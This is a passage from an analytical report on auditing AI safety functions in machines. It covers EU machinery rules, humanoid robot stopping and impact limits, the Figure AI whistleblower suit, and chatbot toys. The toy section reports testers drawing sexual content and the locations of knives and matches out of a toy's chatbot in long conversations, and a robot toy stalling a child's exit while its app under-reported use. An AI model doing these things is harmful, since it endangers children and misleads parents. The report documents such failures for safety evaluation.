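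The rules on independence are much stricter than the general auditing standard. A notified body must not design, sell, use or advise on the machines it assesses. The pay of its managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results, though the body itself still gets part of its income from manufacturers' fees.

A certificate lasts at most five years. That period runs from the date of issue, according to the *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the group in which notified bodies agree on common practice. A maker who obtained a certificate in November 2026 would lose about two months of it, because nobody can use it before 20 January 2027.

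Software is likely to change within five years. Suppose the company retrains the network after eighteen months so that it recognises a new kind of protective suit. The company must tell the notified body about any change to the approved design that could affect conformity, and the body must approve the change. The body must then decide how much of the old evidence still counts. On the strictest view, it needs evidence from another 300,000 approaches.

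The factory that bought the arm might also retrain the network on its own pictures. If this counts as a substantial modification, the factory must have a new conformity assessment done. A change counts only if the maker did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Retraining that raises the miss rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 increases the risk, but it would meet the rest of the definition only if the arm then needed another protective device, and someone would first have to notice the increase.

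### What an assessment of the camera alone leaves out

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises its members to assess only the embedded learned system, not the whole machine around it. The Commission's expert group endorsed this recommendation in November 2025. It follows the wording of Part A, which limits the entry on built-in systems to "those systems". There is a reasonable case for the limit, since about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and most of a robot arm is familiar technology that its maker understands better than any outside assessor.

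Whether the arm hits someone also depends on the rest of the machine. Suppose the network takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a person two metres away, and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, covers about 1.3 metres before the arm stops and has 0.7 metres to spare. Now the company fits a heavier gripper. The camera works as well as before, but the arm takes a full second to stop, so the same person covers 2.1 metres and reaches the arm while it is still moving.

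A careful notified body would write a maximum stopping time into the certificate. The manufacturer must also assess how the parts of its machine affect one another, which makes it responsible for the gripper, but no outsider has to check this work. The same is true of the risks from a shelf that blocks the camera's view or a blade in the gripper, and probably of psychological stress, which comes from the way the whole arm moves. The notified body's number appears beside the CE mark on the machine, and a buyer could easily take it as approval of the whole arm.

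Separately sold components raise a related problem. Once a notified body has approved a camera unit, robot makers can build it into their machines without needing another outside assessment because of it. If a camera that worked well on an assembly line is then installed in a repair bay, where far more workers kneel, only the robot maker's own risk assessment can reveal the problem.

### Does a network that no longer learns count?

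The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Developers usually train a network and freeze it before selling it, so the arm's camera system will not improve with use in the factory. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving, the rule in Part A does not cover most of the products it seems to be about.

Parts of the text support the narrow reading. According to the preamble, compulsory outside assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can do neither. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider how a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve during its life, which suggests that lawmakers had in mind machines that keep changing.

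Intertek (2025), a testing company, sets out both readings and prefers the broad one. It argues that a frozen network still reacts based on what it learned, which makes it unpredictable in a way that ordinary programs are not. DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* also takes the broad reading, using a working definition that includes training before the system goes into operation. DTI is a Danish technological institute, and its certification arm is a notified body under the old directive. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the broad reading, since it would bring more manufacturers to assessment companies.

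Their reading is still the more convincing one. The preamble exempts software that cannot learn and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but nobody programmed the network's reaction to a kneeling worker. Two of the lawmakers' reasons for the rule, opacity and dependence on data, apply equally to a frozen network. Annex III also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, where this could be dangerous. It would be hard for a safety camera that kept learning on the job to meet that requirement. The narrow reading would therefore limit the AI entries in Part A mostly to products that the same law makes very hard to sell.

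The dispute may matter less at first for camera units sold separately. A device that detects people falls under Part B anyway, and its maker can avoid a notified body only by following a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. If no such standard exists for learned detection, the maker needs the outside assessment on either reading. A camera built into a robot arm might not need that assessment on the narrow reading, because robot arms as such are not on the list.

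### Missing standards and weak accident data

The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting on 27 April, records that nine months before the start date, reviewers were still working through about 670 standards written for the old directive. Participants worried that the standards covered the new requirements only partly, especially on cybersecurity and AI, where guidance was still pending. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the machines must meet any new requirements that apply to them. A maker can get a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety.

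Little of the newer guidance concerns AI. IBF Solutions, a compliance software company, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, that the expert group approved four chapters of the official guide on 5 November. The chapter on control systems explains the clauses on outside interference and on the log of software versions, but not those on self-evolving behaviour. In October, the official guide's editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The complete official guide is due before the end of the year and will not be binding, so a court could still choose the narrow reading.

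According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards exist, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. IBF Solutions points to two international technical reports, one on machine learning in machinery and the other on AI and functional safety. These reports are useful to engineers, but following them does not create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

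The accident data are worse. The Commission must consider at least four years of them when it decides whether a type of machine belongs in Annex I, and it has hired a contractor to analyse them. According to the European Commission, the contractor found that national figures were inconsistent, lacked detail and were based on different reporting methods. An attempt to include accidents outside work failed because the European Injury Database has an incompatible structure. Industry representatives and member states both wanted the analysis to examine root causes, especially whether the machine was at fault.

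Without root causes, the figures are almost useless for assessing learned safety functions. "Worker struck by robot arm" could mean that the camera missed the worker, that the brakes were slow or that somebody had switched the system off. The Commission would therefore struggle to show that learned systems are more dangerous than scanners or, in ten years, that compulsory assessment has prevented any injuries. The records of safety decisions, which are kept for one year, could help a great deal, but the regulation allows them to be used only to demonstrate conformity.

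### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes many AI safety components in products. As first adopted, it would have applied to the arm's camera alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but for products in Section B, lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the law for that sector. The omnibus was published on 24 July, with entry into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

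The Commission must now add the requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated acts, which it adopts itself and which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, quality management and post-market monitoring. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, once those exist.

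The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplicated work. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* notes that makers of AI-enabled machines could have faced two sets of obligations for the same safety component. The European Parliament and Council also cite the specific nature of the machinery sector, and insist that the level of protection stay consistent with the AI Act. The check by a notified body remains compulsory because the Machinery Regulation already required it.

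Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue against it on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that could show what went wrong. In their view, the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus supports this, since its preamble lists provisions that let companies include the AI checks in their existing procedures.

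Ståhl and Romani go too far when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It has no rules on training data and bias, but it requires a record of safety decisions, and this requirement would probably apply to a forklift like theirs. Their complaint is still partly right, because the record is for the authorities and the safety representative has no right to see it. The move to Section B did not cause the wait until 2028, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products to 2 August 2028, and they would not have applied to the arm's camera before then.

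Their worry about what happens on that date is harder to answer. The requirements will start to apply automatically to products still in Section A, but for machines the Commission has to finish its delegated acts in time. Nobody yet knows how completely it will carry the requirements over. Late standards were one reason for postponing the AI Act's own deadlines, so a further delay would not be very surprising.

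Ståhl and Romani also warn that narrowing the term "safety component" further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The current definition does not seem to exclude them. It leaves out AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

In 2025 the notified bodies recommended that those that assess learned safety functions should meet some of the AI Act's requirements for assessors, without having to qualify fully under it. They took part of the wording from an article that, since the move, no longer applies to machinery. The Machinery Regulation still requires a notified body to have staff with technical knowledge and suitable experience, but it is unclear how much machine learning expertise this now means.

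### A conventional controller around the learned one

A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the learned component no safety function. In such a design, the network plans the arm's movements, but a simple conventional safety controller sits between the network and the motors. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object. If the distance falls below a fixed limit, the controller cuts the power, and the network cannot override it.

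The auditor can then assume that the network steers the arm straight at every person who approaches. Even so, nobody gets hit unless the scanner, the controller or the brakes also fail, so the probability of an accident cannot be higher than the probability that this conventional part of the system fails. If it has one dangerous failure per million hours, the arm makes unprotected movements towards people at no more than that rate. Engineers can estimate the failure rate from data on how the components wear out and a thorough review of a short program. Nobody has to stage 300,000 approaches, and the estimate still holds after the network is retrained, as long as the arm's speed and stopping time stay within the limits that the engineers assumed.

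The dispute over "self-evolving" also no longer matters, since the network no longer ensures a safety function. The scanner belongs in Part B, and its maker can do the assessment alone by following a suitable standard. The law may therefore not require an outside audit of the design that an outsider could audit most easily. A cautious buyer might still want to pay for one, and it would be fairly cheap.

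The arrangement works when the machine has a safe state that the controller can always reach in time, and when a simple sensor can measure the danger as a distance, speed or force. An arm bolted to the floor usually meets both conditions, although stopping doesn't protect a person whom the arm is already pressing against a wall. The factory must also tolerate unnecessary stops, because the scanner reacts to trolleys as it does to people. If trolleys stop the arm forty times a shift, someone will eventually shrink the protected zone or switch the scanner off.

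The design works badly for the unions' forklift. Forklifts work among shelves and boxes, and one that braked for every object within three metres could not get down an aisle. The forklift has to tell people from boxes, which is why it uses a learned component, so the auditor still has to measure how often that component fails to detect a person. The maker could limit the forklift to a speed at which a contact-sensitive bumper can stop it harmlessly, but many warehouses would find that too slow.

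A manufacturer can also undo the arrangement accidentally. Suppose the arm keeps stopping for pallets, so an engineer sets the controller to ignore the scanner whenever the network recognises a pallet. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, nothing else will stop the arm, so the network has a safety function again. An auditor should therefore trace every signal that can mute a sensor or relax a limit. The network can safely signal the controller to take extra precautions, such as slowing the arm early when it detects someone approaching, but it must never be able to weaken the controller's protections.

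Even a perfect controller is of little use if stopping the machine is dangerous, as with a humanoid robot that falls over when it loses power.

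## Humanoid and home robots: what to test when switching off is not safe

A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls over when they lose power, unlike a robot arm bolted to the floor. An emergency stop button that only cuts the power could therefore drop the robot onto the person who pressed it.

Besides hitting someone, a falling robot can drop its load, or damage its lithium battery and start a fire, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM International, Prather ranks stability as the top safety concern with humanoids.

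A fall can also be much more violent than a collision at walking pace. Figure AI's humanoid, Figure 03, is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and moves at 1.2 metres per second, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At that speed it has about 43 joules of kinetic energy. If its weight is spread evenly from head to foot, toppling from standing releases about 490 joules. If it fell as stiffly as a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and fall more slowly, but an auditor shouldn't assume this when a fault causes the fall.

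### Stopping without falling

Machine builders distinguish between three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. For a humanoid, this could mean putting both feet on the ground, kneeling and switching off. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Agility Robotics, an American company, changed its approach to stopping its humanoid, Digit, safely as it gained experience with the robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. A later version has a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller, which can step in when the main control system has a software bug or makes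 a bad decision.

A controlled descent is a clear improvement, but it is harder to audit than the conventional controller around a factory arm, which only has to cut the power. The descent needs a charged battery, working leg motors, accurate joint sensors and balancing software, some of which may be learned. The auditor should ask what carries out the descent if the main computer fails. If a second, simpler balancing program does, that program needs its own tests.

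Those tests should trigger the stop at bad moments, such as when the robot has one foot in the air, is halfway down a staircase, or is holding a 20-kilogram box. The testers should repeat them with a nearly empty battery and with one knee motor disabled, and record how often the robot falls and how far from its feet it lands. By the rule of three, 300 stops without a fall would put the upper 95% confidence bound on the fall rate at 1% for that mixture of situations. At that rate, a robot that stops itself ten times a day would fall about every ten days. A much lower bound would take tens of thousands of trials. Since real falls damage expensive prototypes, makers will want to run most trials in simulation, and the auditor would need enough physical falls to check that the simulated ones resemble them.

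Even a perfect descent can hurt someone. If a toddler is holding the robot's leg, kneeling may crush a foot, and cutting the power would be worse. The safest response is probably to stand still with the power on, but the robot can choose this only if it detects the toddler. The right way to stop therefore depends on what is around the robot, and tests run only on an empty floor would miss this.

### Distance, speed and force

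The simplest protection is to keep the robot away from people, but a robot that can fall needs more room than one that can't. Suppose Figure 03 and a person are walking towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes one second to brake evenly to a halt. In that time the person covers 1.6 metres and the robot 0.6. If the robot then falls forwards, it reaches another 1.7 metres. It would therefore have to start braking when the person was almost four metres away. Many kitchens don't have that much room, and a robot that helps someone out of a chair can't keep any distance from them.

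When contact is possible, the maker has to limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people without a fence, sets out such limits. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, had a major revision in 2025, and Robot Today reports that the standard's American edition includes the specification's guidance in the main text.

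The 2016 specification allows a robot to press steadily on a person's chest with a force of up to 140 newtons, and allows twice that for a brief blow. It gives no permissible value for a brief blow to the head. Pressure has separate limits, because a narrow object hurts more than a flat one. On the breastbone, the limit for steady contact is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A robot fingertip pressing on one square centimetre of the breastbone with 130 newtons would stay within the force limit but exceed the pressure limit.

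The specification also provides a way to estimate the force of a blow. It models the chest as a 40-kilogram mass behind a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. If Figure 03 walks into someone who is standing still, and its full 60 kilograms contribute to the impact, the combined mass used in the calculation is μ = (40 × 60) / (40 + 60) = 24 kilograms. At the peak of the collision, the spring has absorbed the energy ½μv², which equals F²/2k, so F = v√(μk), where v is the speed and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. At 1.2 metres per second, the force is 1.2 × √(24 × 25,000), or about 930 newtons, more than three times the 280-newton limit for a brief blow.

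To stay within the limit, the robot would have to slow to 0.36 metres per second, and would then take 11 seconds to cross a four-metre room. Padding as springy as the chest would reduce the force at full speed by only about 30%. The estimate is rough, because the specification's model was meant for robot arms and a walking robot may bend at the hips when it hits someone. But even if only half the robot's mass were involved in the collision, the force would be almost 800 newtons.

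A maker will therefore want the robot to walk at full speed when alone and slow down near people. Recognising people in a cluttered home will probably require a learned component, so the force limit is only as dependable as that component. The pressure limits also come from experiments on when healthy adults begin to feel pain, but a home robot may bump into a small child or an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

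### The unfinished standards

In the proposal for a standard on balancing robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) said its existing standards were not enough. Its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. Companies were already using balancing robots at the time.

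The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is now a committee draft, which means that the responsible committee is reviewing it. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid steered by remote control is therefore excluded, even though it would fall just as hard as one that steers itself. The draft also leaves out hazards from severe conditions, such as work in freezers, and from dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

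Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes sense while designs change quickly, but an auditor can check an outcome only if the standard also states how to measure it.

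A European version is also planned, and the German standards body DIN lists it as a project that began on 9 January 2026. Even if the international text appears on schedule, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will already have applied for about a year and a half. During that time, a notified body that assesses a walking robot's learned safety functions will have to work out for itself what counts as an acceptable fall.

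The relevant document for home robots is the revision of ISO 13482, a 2014 standard. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the revised version covers service robots in personal and commercial settings but has no requirements for robots that carry people. Formal consultation on the draft closed in November 2024. In May 2026 the draft was moving into final approval, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute.

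The interview's introduction says that the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee's criticism is narrower. Lee accepts that the standard specifies impact limits, but objects that it has no binding criteria or tests for hazards that arise from how a person and a robot affect each other. For example, if a robot pauses in a doorway, an elderly resident may step back to let it pass and trip over the rug. The robot would still pass a collision test because it touched nobody.

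The complaint about enforcement is weak, because standards generally leave enforcement to the law. The lack of tests matters more, because each auditor would have to choose their own, as with learned safety functions in factories. Lee also rejects the obvious remedy of restricting the robot to tested conditions. Visitors, pets, clutter and frail residents are normal in a home, so a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms would be of little use. Lee adds that any test has to treat somebody's way of walking as normal, and that older people, who are often the intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

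China has moved faster: its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a system of standards for humanoid robots and other AI with a body on 28 February 2026. Robot Today reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users helped develop it, including the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot. The system's six parts range from terminology and components to safety, ethics and particular uses, and include the training data for the robots' AI models. That would help an auditor of a learned component, since the current American standard does not address how developers train the AI.

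The Chinese system also gives each robot an intelligence grade from one to five, which stays the same wherever the robot is used. The revised ISO 10218, by contrast, refers only to a "collaborative application" and no longer to a "collaborative robot", because a robot that is safe when it folds towels may be dangerous when it carries knives. The ISO approach is more convincing for judging safety, since falls and recognition errors depend heavily on the surroundings. It is also more expensive, because every new task needs a new assessment, and a family that gives its robot a different task each day will not commission one each time. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, warned in a study of humanoid standards that separate efforts could produce conflicting requirements, and these two approaches already conflict to some extent.

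The Chinese system also includes targets for the mean time between failures. These are useful for deciding how often a robot needs repair, but they are a poor guide to how much harm it might do. A robot could run for a thousand hours without a breakdown and still leave a pan of hot oil within a child's reach every evening.

### Gentle movements that cause harm

The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a demonstration in which a Figure robot removed a single pill from a medication box and dispensed five millilitres from a syringe. Its fingertips can detect a force of three grams, or about 0.03 newtons. Handing over the wrong pill takes no more force than handing over the right one, so a robot could poison someone while using thousands of times less force than the contact limit for the chest.

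The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a learned system that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movement. In Figure's version, one part interprets language and plans the task, while another connects the sensors to the joints and runs 200 times a second. Suppose a woman asks for her evening tablets. The planning part could mishear "evening", misread a label or choose her husband's box. The movement part could pick up two tablets stuck together. The touch sensors might detect the extra tablet, but they can't detect that the robot has the wrong box.

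Homes have many hazards of this kind. A robot could put a blanket over a heater, or pour bleach into a bucket that already contains an acidic cleaner. A conventional safety controller would not detect either hazard, because it measures only distance, speed and force.

Some of these hazards allow a conventional check. The robot could scan the barcode on a medicine packet, and a short ordinary program could compare it with the prescription and the time of day before allowing the gripper to pick the packet up. An auditor could review that program in an afternoon. The check fails once the tablets are loose in a weekly organiser, and a barcode check can't detect a pan too close to the edge of the cooker. The maker could also forbid the robot to handle medicines, in which case the auditor should test whether a persistent user can talk it into doing so.

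For the remaining hazards, the auditor needs a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of scenes and instructions with rules for scoring what the robot does. The robot has to act in a simulator or a mock kitchen, and the auditor then checks the state of the room. Asking questions is not enough, because a model that correctly explains why bleach is dangerous may still pour it. The benchmark also needs pairs of scenes in which the same instruction is harmless in one and dangerous in the other. "Put the tablets on the table" is harmless when an adult lives alone but dangerous when a two-year-old is sitting there. The harmless scenes are needed because a robot that refused every instruction would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

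Results from ordinary household trials can't substitute for this. In September 2026 Figure reported that its Helix 2.5 model had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Modern Robotics &amp; A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's founder, gives these figures and adds that nobody has independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations. The completion rate helps show how useful the robot is. A safety auditor would want to know what happened in the other 183 trials, because stopping in front of a closed door and dropping a glass beside a child would each count as one failure. A completed trial could also have been dangerous, for example if the robot loaded the dishwasher but left a knife on the floor.

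Even if none of the 420 trials had endangered anyone, the upper confidence bound would be about 0.7%. At that rate, a robot that did twenty chores a day would endanger someone about once a week. The true bound is probably higher, because the 420 trials took place in only 30 homes and trials in the same home were not fully independent.

Passing a benchmark of 1,000 dangerous scenes without an error would lower the bound to 0.3%, but only for similar scenes. This would be good evidence that the model recognises the hazards its testers thought of. If the test ran in a simulator, it would not show that the robot's real hand can keep hold of a wet glass. A maker could also train its model on published scenes until it passed, so the auditor would have to keep some scenes secret and replace them after use.

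### The Figure AI lawsuit

Figure once planned to do much of this testing itself. heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* describes a safety centre that would test the robots' stability when standing and moving, their recognition of people and animals, and their evasive movements. Robert Gruendel, the engineer who headed product safety at Figure, announced the centre.

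On 21 November 2025 Gruendel sued Figure in a federal court in California. He claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Landymore reports Gruendel's allegations about impact tests on Figure 02, the model before Figure 03, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. Gruendel says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and the tests measured impacts twenty times higher than the pain threshold. He estimated that it could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Another robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

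Other allegations concern the company's safety process. Gruendel says he showed investors a safety plan that contributed to their decision to invest, and that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, later gutted it. Edelberg also allegedly removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. Kalil adds in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that Figure allegedly gave up certification of the emergency stop and let employees stand close to the robots without the required barriers or training.

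Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" the claims in court. According to the complaint, Gruendel had received a raise and a positive review only weeks before the dismissal on 2 September 2025, and Figure cited a change in business direction at the time. In the company's favour, Gruendel wrote publicly in June 2025 that Figure's "safety-forward approach" consistently prioritized the highest risks. This is fairly weak evidence, because a safety manager has obvious reasons to praise an employer in public, and the post was largely about the battery.

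According to Modern Robotics & A.I., none of the claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026. Even a trial might not settle whether the robot was dangerous. The law firm DDG explains in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that one of the Californian laws behind the suit protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Gruendel could therefore win even if the impact measurements were wrong, and Figure could win despite accurate measurements by showing that it had other reasons for the dismissal.

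An outside auditor with access to the company's records could settle much of the technical dispute. For the impact tests, the auditor would need the raw force curves, the sensor's calibration, the body part the target represented, and the robot's software version and speed setting. The speed setting could matter most. If the testers had switched off a limit that is always active in normal use, the figures show what the motors can do but are much weaker evidence of the risk to someone standing nearby. If the robot could reach the same speed during ordinary work, or through a software fault, Gruendel's warning was justified.

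"Twenty times the threshold of pain" also needs a reference point. If the threshold was the 130 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for steady pressure on the forehead, the robot hit with about 2,600 newtons. The force needed to break a skull depends heavily on where the skull is hit and on the size of the object, so the auditor would have to check how Gruendel got from the measurement to the estimate.

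For the refrigerator incident, joint data from the seconds before the punch could show whether the software commanded the movement or a motor acted without a command, and video could show where the employee stood. For the removed feature, the auditor would compare drawings from before and after the removal and look for a new risk assessment signed by someone responsible for safety. DDG notes that, according to the complaint, the safety staff never approved the removal. Dated versions of the safety plan and the copy investors received would show what Figure cut and when. Letters between Figure and the certifier would show whether the company abandoned certification of the emergency stop or only postponed it.

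The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If that is true, an auditor would have to estimate how often the robots came close to hurting someone from whatever joint data the company kept and from the memories of its staff. Gruendel created a survey for employees to report injuries and near misses anonymously, but some brought their concerns directly to him instead, so the survey alone would probably undercount incidents.

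## Toys with built-in chatbots: what existing toy tests leave out

A teddy bear with a built-in chatbot can tell a four-year-old where to look for matches, even though it is too light and soft to injure a child by falling over, as a humanoid robot might. Mattel's Hello Barbie held conversations over the internet in 2015, but its replies came from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, and an inspector could have read every one. The newer toys send the child's words to a large language model, which composes a new reply each time.

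### PIRG's tests

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of such toys. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published it on 13 November 2025. The testers bought four toys, but one could not hold an internet connection long enough to be worth testing. The other three were Kumma, a $99 plush bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy; Curio's Grok, a plush rocket for ages 3 to 12 that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10.

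The testers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Grok deflected most of these questions but suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, gave likely places for plastic bags and matches. Kumma did the same for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised the child to ask an adult. Early in a conversation, all three toys mostly dodged questions about sex, drugs and violence.

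The testers then talked to the toys for ten minutes to an hour, and Kumma's behaviour changed. One tester chatted about a children's cartoon and ideas for a date, then mentioned sexual kinks. Kumma explained the idea, listed several varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it brought up teacher-student and parent-child role play unprompted.

Grok kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3 usually forgot each question before the next one, so a conversation could not drift far, which probably made it duller and safer. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An auditor who asked Kumma a thousand separate questions would therefore have learned almost nothing about how it behaved forty minutes into a conversation.

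Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way the testers did. They also found that the toys answered the same question differently at different times, and present the replies only as a sample. So the tests show that Kumma could fail badly, but not how often it would fail with a real child. The questions about household objects are more realistic, because a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are.

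When a tester asked to leave, Miko 3 once showed a scared expression and proposed another activity. When another said they wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. An auditor would need a criterion for how much a toy may do to keep a child's attention, which is harder to write than a rule about matches. Miko's app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for over an hour, which would have misled a parent relying on it.

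### Withdrawal, return and later tests

FoloToy withdrew all its AI toys and told PIRG that it was carrying out a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to Futurism's *Bear Market*. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* dates the suspension to one day after PIRG's report, while OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (20 November 2025) dates it to earlier that week.

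FoloToy restarted sales on a Monday, almost certainly 24 November, eleven days after PIRG published. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reports that FoloToy described its audit as deep, company-wide and internal. *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the audit took a week and that FoloToy claimed to have improved its content moderation and child-safety protections.

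FoloToy examined its own products, so this was a first-party audit. Ten testers working eight hours a day could hold 400 hour-long conversations in a five-day week. If no conversation went wrong, the upper confidence bound on the share of bad conversations would be 0.75%. A child who talked to the bear for an hour every day could still have a bad conversation about every four months. The result would also cover only one toy running one model, while FoloToy sells several toys and lets customers choose the model.

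Journalists who tried to find out which model the returning bear used got three different answers. Gizmodo found GPT-4o named on FoloToy's website. Futurism found two versions of the newer GPT-5.1 on the page where customers choose a model, although OpenAI had suspended the company. AFP found Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, named on the website. An outside auditor would have to establish which model the bear uses before testing it.

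PIRG tested Kumma again in December and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. That is a real improvement, but FoloToy knew from the first report which topics to fix, so the retest is weaker evidence about topics that PIRG had not published. Combs (2025) reports that PIRG still had larger concerns about the industry. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* covers PIRG's December research and NBC's own tests of five toys, including a different FoloToy product and an Alilo rabbit.

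In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media for children, reported that 27% of the outputs in its tests of AI toys were inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm or drugs. The percentage depends on which questions the testers asked, so it is not an estimate of the share of inappropriate replies a child would hear at home.

### What a toy laboratory measures

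American law already requires third-party testing of products for children aged 12 or younger. For the small-parts test, the laboratory uses a tube 1.25 inches wide and 2.25 inches long, about the size of a small child's throat. If a loose part fits inside, the toy is unsuitable for children under three. Chemical limits include 100 parts per million for lead and 0.1% for each of eight phthalates, which are used to soften plastic. The laboratory also checks for fire hazards, strong magnets and batteries that a child could get at. The European Commission's *Toy safety* lists similar risks for the EU: mechanical, chemical and electrical risks, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity.

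Kumma could meet all these requirements and still tell a child where the knives are. The sound test, for example, measures how loud the toy is but doesn't check what it says.

Conversation is also harder to test by the same methods. A laboratory can measure the lead in one bear and assume that others from the same batch contain about as much, and the amount will not change after the sale. But suppose a toy tells a child where to find matches once in every 200 times the child asks. A laboratory that asked 20 times would miss the problem about nine times out of ten, and passing the test would be little evidence of how the bear will behave after its next software update.

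Auditors should also compare a toy's age label with its advertising. Common Sense Media found AI toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertising showed children aged three to eight. A maker might hope that such a label exempts its toy from the compulsory tests for younger children's toys.

### Three companies behind one toy

When a child asks a chatbot toy a question, the microphone records it and speech-recognition software turns it into text. An app or server adds standing instructions, such as "you are a friendly bear talking to a small child", and perhaps the earlier conversation. The language model writes a reply, a filter may check it, and the toy reads it aloud. One company can do several of these jobs, but they are often split between companies.

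| Company | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | Complaints and returned toys, plus any conversations the app developer shares | The microphone, age label and advertising; the choice of partners; whether the toy stays on sale |
| App developer | The standing instructions, the filters and usually the transcripts | The instructions and filters, how much the toy remembers, the parental controls |
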